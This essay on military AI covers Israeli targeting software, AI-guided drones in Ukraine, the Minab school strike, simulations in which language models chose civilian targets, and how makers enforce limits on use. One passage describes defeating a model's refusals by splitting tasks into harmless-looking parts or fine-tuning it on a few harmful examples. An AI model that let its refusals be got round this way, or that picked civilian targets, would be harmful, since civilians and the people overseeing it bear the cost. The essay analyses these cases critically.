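Critics of military AI cite Israel's targeting software more than any other. Radeljić names Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy among the systems that reportedly automate the choice of targets. According to press reports, Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a listed man has gone home. Radeljić also names Iron Dome, but that system protects civilians by shooting down rockets, so its inclusion shouldn't count against targeting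 software.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said that early in the war the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army relied on it after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

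The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must check each target independently. Part of this disagreement is about what to call the system, since a database that rates people by suspicion does much of what the officers described. The rest is about how carefully analysts checked the targets, which outsiders can't determine from six anonymous interviews and the military's denial.

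Commanders' decisions probably mattered most. The officers told Abraham that the army at first accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and often bombed men at home because they were easier to find there. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of Hamas's attack in October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged loosening its rules but said it had followed the law.

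A hypothetical example shows how much such rules can matter. If an army attacks 100 men at home from a list that is 90 per cent correct, it attacks 10 men by mistake. If each attack also kills three other people in the house, 310 civilians die. A perfect list would save 40 of them: the 10 men listed by mistake and the 30 people killed with them. An order that halved the number of bystanders killed would save 150, without any change to the software.

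But the software made it possible to apply those rules far more often. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that people used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day. An officer with 50 targets a year can study each for a week, and permissive rules do less damage when they are applied to fewer targets.

Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. In August that year, the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database had listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead when the ministry's count was 53,000. On those figures, about 17 per cent of the dead were fighters. The military disputed the figures, and the true share may be higher because the army can't name every fighter it kills. An army can therefore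 use advanced targeting software and still kill huge numbers of civilians, though nobody knows how many would have died without the software.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced better figures on whether AI helps drones hit their targets. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that automatic guidance over the last stretch of a flight could raise a small drone's hit rate from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent. The estimate covers hits on targets that a pilot has chosen and doesn't count harm to civilians. Civilians probably benefit only a little when fewer drones crash in the wrong place, because few people still live where most of these drones fly.

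Finding targets automatically is harder. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, saying that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not the result of a controlled test, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate the weakness. Adjusting a program to find more hidden soldiers would probably also make it flag more farmers as targets.

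United Nations monitors reported that short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured more than 2,600 by the end of April 2025, most of them in Russian attacks. People steered nearly all of these drones by live video, so many pilots could see whom they were about to hit. A separate UN commission concluded that Russian forces had committed a crime against humanity by deliberately hunting civilians around the city of Kherson. Russia denies targeting civilians.

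Arkin could rightly say that these pilots support the argument for machines, since a drone that recognised only military vehicles would not have chased a cyclist. But an army that wants to kill civilians won't buy such a drone, and an engineer who improves the guidance of its drones helps it kill them. The war provides good evidence about how well AI-guided drones hit their targets, but neither side publishes a count of the civilians they have killed, so there is almost no evidence about whether the software spares civilians.

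### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the school gained three public entrances, and its walls were painted blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used this data to set the target coordinates without checking newer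 images. An American analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says that nobody ever saw the note, partly because the military's systems didn't share information.

People soon blamed AI for the strike on the Iranian school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who disagreed. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. They said that Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that some people at Central Command had expected it to flag outdated intelligence about the site, which it didn't do. Erfan (2026) retells Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates them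 by naming only AI as a cause.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false label and failed to correct it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision. If all of this is right, the officers made the same kind of mistake as the students in the flight simulator, who assumed nothing was wrong because an aid gave no warning.

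Besides proposing targets, Maven helped officers choose weapons to strike them, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Commanders, not the software, decided how fast to attack, and they ordered strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half.

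The Pentagon's leaders had also removed many of the people whose job was to catch such mistakes. ProPublica reports that about 90 per cent of the department's work on preventing civilian harm had ended. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the department refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

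Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases listed the embassy at its old address. People drawing up a target list by hand could have included the school too, since the base next to it was an obvious target. But they could hardly have prepared as many targets in the same time, and might have looked at each for longer.

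A more accurate missile would not have helped, because the missiles hit the target officers had chosen. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Software that compared the target with recent satellite pictures might have saved the children. Arkin and Galliott hope for roughly this kind of safeguard.

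After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The company told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. This is a fair response to the charge that Maven mislabelled the school, but a weaker one to the charge that Palantir should have foreseen the problem. Old data is common in large databases, and a tool for approving targets in minutes leaves officers little time to notice it.

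### The official response, and the rest of the campaign

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Michigan Public reported that by 12 March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT, which quoted an official who attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections.

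In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike, on the same day as the one at Minab, killed 22 civilians. The White House dismissed the findings, and Central Command denied responsibility for Lamerd. The findings are about the attacker's conduct and would be just as serious if no computer had been involved.

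One strike isn't enough to tell whether AI made the whole campaign more or less deadly for civilians, and Stanley's count of 13,000 targets doesn't include deaths. In an earlier and much smaller operation in February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that Maven had helped to identify. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes reports of up to three civilians killed in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one casualty. The better outcome fits the idea that the pace of strikes matters more than the software, but the two operations differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

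Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to less than 30 per cent in conditions such as poor visibility. These figures count against the claim that machines already see better than people, but they are at least two years old. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the failure was in the records rather than in image recognition.

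### Language models as commanders

Armed forces now use language models to propose targets, so it matters which targets the models choose when nobody corrects them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 with each of three models. One model played all six countries in each war, which lasted 14 turns. Each turn, it could take three actions per country from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyberattacks and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Power stations and railway stations counted as dual-use, and hospitals and refugee camps as civilian.

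| Model | Wars with any strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per war | Dual-use targets struck per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

If the six countries used all 252 of their actions, even Llama chose a civilian target only about once in 70 decisions. That rate is still alarming for a system that might suggest 1,000 targets a day. The models also chose deadlier strikes as the wars went on. Estimated deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

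Drinkall had no human players to compare with the models, so the test can't show that the models would do worse than officers. The menu offered hospitals as targets, which a real planning system might not, and no officer reviewed the choices. But Llama chose significantly more civilian targets than Gemini, so an army's choice of model partly determines how much risk civilians will face.

Other researchers give models plainly unlawful orders and count how often they refuse. Drinkall argues that this isn't enough, because much of the harm in war comes from unclear cases. In the Minab case, for example, the request to Maven looked like an ordinary strike on a naval base, not a strike on a school. A model trained to refuse war crimes would have had no reason to object unless it checked the facts.

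Drinkall's three models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of them. Payne was studying escalation, so his results don't show how often the newer models would choose a hospital over an airbase, but they are a reason not to assume that more capable models are more restrained. An army could rerun Drinkall's test on every model it installs and have its own targeting officers play the same wars for comparison.

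### The records that would settle it

Simulations can't replace records of real strikes. For each strike, an auditor would need to know whether a person or a program first proposed the target, how old the evidence was, how long the officer took to approve the strike, and how many civilians the officer expected it to kill. Someone independent would then have to establish how many civilians died. The auditor would also need the proposals that officers rejected, since a program that repeatedly proposes schools as targets may look harmless in the strike records if officers reject every one.

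The best test would compare similar units that received the software at different times. If civilian deaths per strike fell when each unit started using it, the humanitarian case would gain a lot of support. It would lose most of that support if the number of strikes grew so much that total civilian deaths rose. Commanders might use the software mainly for easy targets, so the auditor would have to compare strikes of the same kind, such as those on vehicles in open country.

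Central Command and the Israeli and Ukrainian armed forces hold most of these records. Suppliers may hold some technical logs, but they often can't see what happens on a classified network. Groups like Airwars count deaths independently and usually can't tell which strikes involved AI. These groups knew about Maven's part in the 2024 strikes because an American official mentioned it to a reporter. It is reasonable to keep plans and sources secret, but auditors with security clearances could examine old strikes and publish totals without revealing either.

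Until an armed force allows this, the claim that faster targeting spares civilians rests largely on the word of those who sell or use the software. An engineer has more reason to trust a narrow safeguard, such as a check that stops a weapon from firing at a listed hospital. She can test it before anyone uses it, and it doesn't help the army find more people to attack.

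## Whether a maker's limits on use can hold

Engineers can test a check that stops a drone from striking hospitals before the drone leaves the factory, but most of the limits that firms attach to their products are harder to test because they concern what customers do later, often in secret. A robot maker may promise that nobody will arm its machines, or it may vet customers before a sale. An AI firm may forbid some uses in a contract, train its model to refuse them, or run the model on its own servers so that it can cut a customer off. Firms that sell dual-use systems to armed forces often cite such limits to justify the sale. The limits are worth little unless the maker would learn of a breach and could act on it.

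### The robot makers' pledge

In 2014 Clearpath, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, became the first robotics company to promise not to build "killer robots", by which it meant autonomous weapons, but it kept its military customers. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and Unitree in a wider promise, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The six firms pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, such as four-legged machines, or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' plans for the robots "when possible" and to look for technical features that would reduce the risk.

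The pledge allows plenty of military work. ZME Science noted that the signatories had no objection to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots told Fortune (2022) that the pledge did not rule out future cooperation with armed forces. A firm can therefore sell an army an unarmed robot that carries shells to a gun.

Boston Dynamics, an American firm owned by Hyundai, forbids buyers to use its robots as weapons or to "harm or intimidate any person or animal", and it seems to have kept to this pledge. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), its chief lawyer told Congress that American and allied forces use the robots to deal with homemade bombs and to guard sites, which the pledge allows. In May 2026 Semafor reported that the company had cancelled a sale to a firm that equips police departments. The police would have fitted its Spot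 robot with "flash bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise. An internal ethics committee had approved the deal, whose terms limited the robot to cases such as hostage-taking and armed suspects. The company backed out after employees objected that it couldn't control what the police did with the robot, and said the sale risked undermining its pledge.

Less is known about three of the other signatories, but no armed robot from any of them is widely known. ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of inspection robots, still had the text of the letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, on its website in July 2026. Agility makes a humanoid robot for warehouses. Rockwell Automation, which bought Clearpath in 2023, lists the military among Clearpath's markets, and neither of Clearpath's promises forbids sales to the military.

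According to Scott's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, staff at Open Robotics helped write the letter. But the organisation is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software that anyone may download and change, and the US Army has developed a military version of it. Even if Open Robotics keeps its own promise not to arm robots, it has no control over who builds on its code.

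### Unitree

Of the signatories, the Chinese firm Unitree has the most military use of its robots to explain. According to Kharon, a company that investigates sanctions risks, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots working alongside soldiers and armed drones in an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with a rifle on its back hits a target and the Unitree logo is visible. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes modified Unitree robots spreading since 2024 through the Chinese army formations that face India.

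Reporters sometimes blame Unitree for other companies' robots. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (June 2026) showed armed "robotic wolves" without naming their maker. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, linked them to a Unitree model. But Michael Martina of Reuters attributes the "Robot Wolf" that appeared in mock beach landings in October 2025 to another Chinese company.

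Unitree says that it makes robots for civilians and doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That may be literally true, since an army can buy a robot from a shop or borrow one from a university. But the firm also pledged to review how its customers intended to use its robots. Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers hold licences for classified defence work or military production. One, North University of China, stated in December 2022, two months after the pledge, that it had bought a Unitree product for "weapon science and technology". A serious review should have caught that order, unless a reseller handled it. On this evidence, Unitree has not kept the part of the pledge about customers.

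Outsiders may never find out how much Unitree knows about military use of its products. China introduced rules in March 2025 restricting what anyone may publish about its military, and a RAND researcher told Kharon that the company could not lawfully disclose details of such use even if it had them.

### Firms that made no such promise

A pledge by six firms doesn't bind the rest of the industry. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor, sold its first four-legged robots to the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. It has shipped about 1,000, mostly for surveillance and search. Hi-Tech.ua's *China also introduced a robot dog with a machine gun* describes how American marines have tried out versions with rifles.

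Other firms offer humanoids. Foundation, a start-up, has a $24 million Pentagon contract and has begun testing its robots in Ukraine, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pentagon Engages Humanoid Robot Startups for Defense*. The robots inspect and carry weapons for now, but the company plans to move them towards the front line. The US Army has also launched a contest for humanoids whose possible roles include attacking in cities. In China, military researchers have modelled troops and six "combat robots" assaulting a building, using equipment the researchers expect to have in five to ten years. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found no evidence that an armed humanoid had joined an operational Chinese unit. Outside demonstrations, the machines still use too much energy and fail too often.

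### Resale, modification and locks

Once a robot leaves the factory, its maker may not know who owns it. In 2022 Russia unveiled the M-81, a robot dog with a rocket launcher. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs* (2025) identifies it as a modified Unitree. Ukraine got about 30 Chinese-made robot dogs through a British company. Fiorillo told Congress that a flamethrower-carrying robot on sale in the United States is a Unitree under another brand. Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree and wants Congress to restrict it, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the flamethrower robot with a Unitree.

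DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's civilian drones, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to try to keep its products out of the war. Volunteers and traders kept buying DJI drones in other countries and taking them to the front, and Russian programmers distributed software that removed some of the company's built-in restrictions.

Reviewing customers works best for expensive products with few buyers. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and the cheapest model costs $1,600, so nobody could investigate every buyer. Kharon put the price of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot at $75,000, and at that price the company can ask buyers more questions. Boston Dynamics also leases Spot, under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). A company that leases out a robot can normally demand it back if the customer breaks the terms, a right it would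 usually lose by selling the robot.

Governments also impose controls. Exporters of weapons or sensitive dual-use goods often need a licence, and the buyer may have to sign a certificate promising not to resell them. These controls can also apply abroad. American rules, for example, cover the resale of American goods from one foreign country to another, and some foreign products made with American technology. But such controls are much harder to enforce abroad. At least five of Unitree's university customers are on American or Canadian export-control lists, and neither government can easily check what a Chinese company sells to a Chinese university. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on a list of Chinese military companies, which limits the Pentagon's own use of the robots but does not affect what the Chinese army buys.

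A lock built into the hardware would stay with the robot when it changed owners. But a rifle fired by its own radio only needs the robot to carry it, and the robot's software can't easily tell the rifle from a camera of the same weight. In 2023 American marines fastened a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot and fired it remotely.

A lock that lets the maker disable a stolen machine is more realistic. In 2022 Russian soldiers took tractors and combine harvesters worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and drove some of them to Chechnya, where they wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. The lock worked because the dealer knew about the theft and the machines could receive a signal. A robot's new owner can disconnect it from the internet or replace its computer. An army would also be reluctant to buy a weapon that a foreign company could switch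 off.

### Training a model to refuse

Software firms can build a limit into the product by training a model to decline some requests, even when nobody from the firm is monitoring its use. But a user can often split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, such as summarising one man's movements and then estimating when he will be at home.

A customer who can train the model further may be able to remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it obeyed nearly any harmful instruction. They did this through OpenAI's own service, where the company could look for such attempts. A firm that publishes its model for download can't monitor how others train it. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use, but in 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese military had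 adapted one for intelligence work. Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, has shown a military vehicle that runs on a DeepSeek model, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025).

A large customer can also ask the maker for a model that refuses fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates".

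OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that the company rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. According to a separate paper, both sides agreed on 6 February to a contract version with the same number. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

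The denials may well be true, since government offices do release the wrong papers. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing that section. At the very least, its officials wanted a model that rarely refused requests. They could have had an innocent reason, since a bomb-disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives. But refusals that would protect civilians and refusals that just get in the way both count towards the refusal rate, so a contract that only requires a low rate gives the maker a reason to remove both.

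### OpenAI's terms and Google's

OpenAI has published extracts from its February 2026 agreement, with an addition made in March, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google has not published its April agreement. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

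| Subject | OpenAI (published) | Google (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | Model will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them, or for target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance; the exception for human oversight may apply here too |
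| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
| Military decisions | No clause published | Google may not control or veto lawful ones |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only, never on a device such as a drone | Google describes access to its models "including on Google infrastructure" |
| Supplier's staff | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part | Nothing reported |
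| If the government breaks the terms | OpenAI says it could end the contract | Nothing reported |

Both companies say they oppose the use of AI for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but neither clause rules out much. OpenAI's depends on what the law and the Pentagon already require, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive lets an officer launch an autonomous weapon without approving each target. Google's clause covers more because it mentions target selection. But its "should not" is weaker than "will not", and critics cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) argue that such language isn't legally binding. The clause could also leave the Pentagon to decide what oversight is "appropriate".

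OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limits. The published sentence about testing gives the date of the 2023 directive, but the one about human control gives no date. Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, so lawyers could disagree about which version applies.

Running the model only in the cloud is probably a better safeguard than either clause. OpenAI's model can't guide a drone that has lost its radio link, because the model runs in a data centre. But the model could still choose targets for drones that have a working link.

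OpenAI's terms on surveillance are stronger. The February text named only "private information", which would have left out location and browsing records the government buys from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The March addition covers purchased data, and the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the ban applies to "intentional" surveillance, so an analyst tracking a foreigner might still read Americans' messages to that person.

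### What a supplier can see

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that OpenAI's February contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which is entirely blacked out. It found no such section in the papers released on Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That absence counts less against the two companies because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

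OpenAI's contract also lets the company send engineers to combat commands. These engineers are better placed than anyone at headquarters to notice a breach, but secrecy rules may stop them from describing it to colleagues who lack a clearance or to the public. They will also work beside the officers whose conduct they would have to report.

The Next Web reports that Google can't monitor how the Pentagon uses its models on classified networks. Anthropic, the supplier that had fought hardest over the uses of its model, had the same problem while its two limits were still in force. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school at Minab, the most notorious of the war, he said he didn't know.

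### Project Nimbus and Microsoft's withdrawal

A firm that hosts its own software can cut off a customer unless it has signed away that right. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google has said the contract isn't aimed at sensitive military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing Israeli government documents, that both companies had agreed not to suspend Israel's access even if it broke their terms of service. Israeli officials had apparently foreseen that employees or shareholders might press for this. If the report is right, Google and Amazon could have to keep supplying the service even after discovering a serious breach.

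Microsoft had kept the power to withdraw its services, and it used that power in 2025. On 6 August, the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

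This is the best-known case of a large technology firm enforcing a limit against an army, and enforcement took about seven weeks. But the system had been running since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after journalists published leaked information. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

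The inquiry also shows that, contrary to a common excuse, a supplier can sometimes detect misuse without reading a customer's files. Microsoft said it had respected its customer's privacy by examining its own business records instead of the stored calls. Those records supported parts of the story, such as how much storage the unit was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft could have checked the same kinds of records earlier.

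### Ranking the means

The table ranks the means of enforcing a maker's limits from most to least useful, based on how a breach would be discovered and what the maker could then do.

| Means | What would reveal a breach | What the maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting on the maker's servers | Usage and billing records | Cut off access within hours |
| Remote lock in a machine | Its location, while it is connected | Disable it |
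| Contract clause | An audit, a leak or a complaint | End the contract or sue |
| Review of customers | Usually journalists, after delivery | Refuse the next order |
| Refusals trained into a copy the customer runs | Almost nothing | Change the next version |
| Public pledge | Photographs or leaks | Protest, or stop selling |

The details of a sale can change this order. Hosting would drop to near the bottom under terms like those reported for Nimbus. Trained refusals rank low because a maker rarely learns that someone has bypassed them. But they can prevent some misuse that no contract would catch, and they work much better when the maker also hosts the model. A pledge can matter more than its rank suggests if employees hold the company to it, as they did at Boston Dynamics.

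OpenAI uses hosting, model refusals, a contract and its own staff to enforce its limits, so its published terms are considerably better than what Google reportedly accepted. They still depend on OpenAI being willing to cut off the Pentagon during a war, soon after the government tried to ruin Anthropic for keeping two limits on how its models were used.

### When a limit lowers the maker's responsibility

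Lepora and Goodin judge an accomplice partly by how much she contributed and what she knew or should have known. A limit on use can reduce a maker's blame on both counts. Suppose a mining company passes a robot maker's checks, buys ten robots and secretly sells them to a militia. The company deceived the maker despite its reasonable care, so the maker bears little blame. If the maker then sees its robots on television with guns on their backs and keeps sending spare parts, its earlier care no longer excuses it.

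Unitree is close to that position. Public evidence of armed Unitree robots has been available to it since 2025 at the latest, and its pledge shows that it understood the danger. A Chinese company may find it very risky to refuse customers with ties to the army, and that partly excuses Unitree, but it could at least stop presenting itself as a firm that keeps its robots out of war.

Microsoft's withdrawal reduced its responsibility for whatever Unit 8200 did afterwards, but not for the previous three years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021 and discussed moving large amounts of the unit's data to Azure. Microsoft says he didn't know what the data would be, but a company that stores that much data for a spy agency has good reason to ask what it is.

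A limit mostly improves appearances if the maker can't detect a breach and has given up the means to respond. Google's reported terms come close to this, since the company names two uses it opposes, can't veto them, and must help adjust the filters that might prevent them. The clause has some value, because an officer who objects to an order could cite it, and so could a congressional committee. But it does little to reduce Google's responsibility, and it proves that the company foresaw both uses.

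Even a limit that holds perfectly doesn't reduce suppliers' responsibility for the uses it permits. If officers ask OpenAI's model to rank buildings for bombing and a person approves each strike, nobody has broken the published clause on autonomous weapons. The people who supplied the model are as responsible for their part in those strikes as they would be without the clause.
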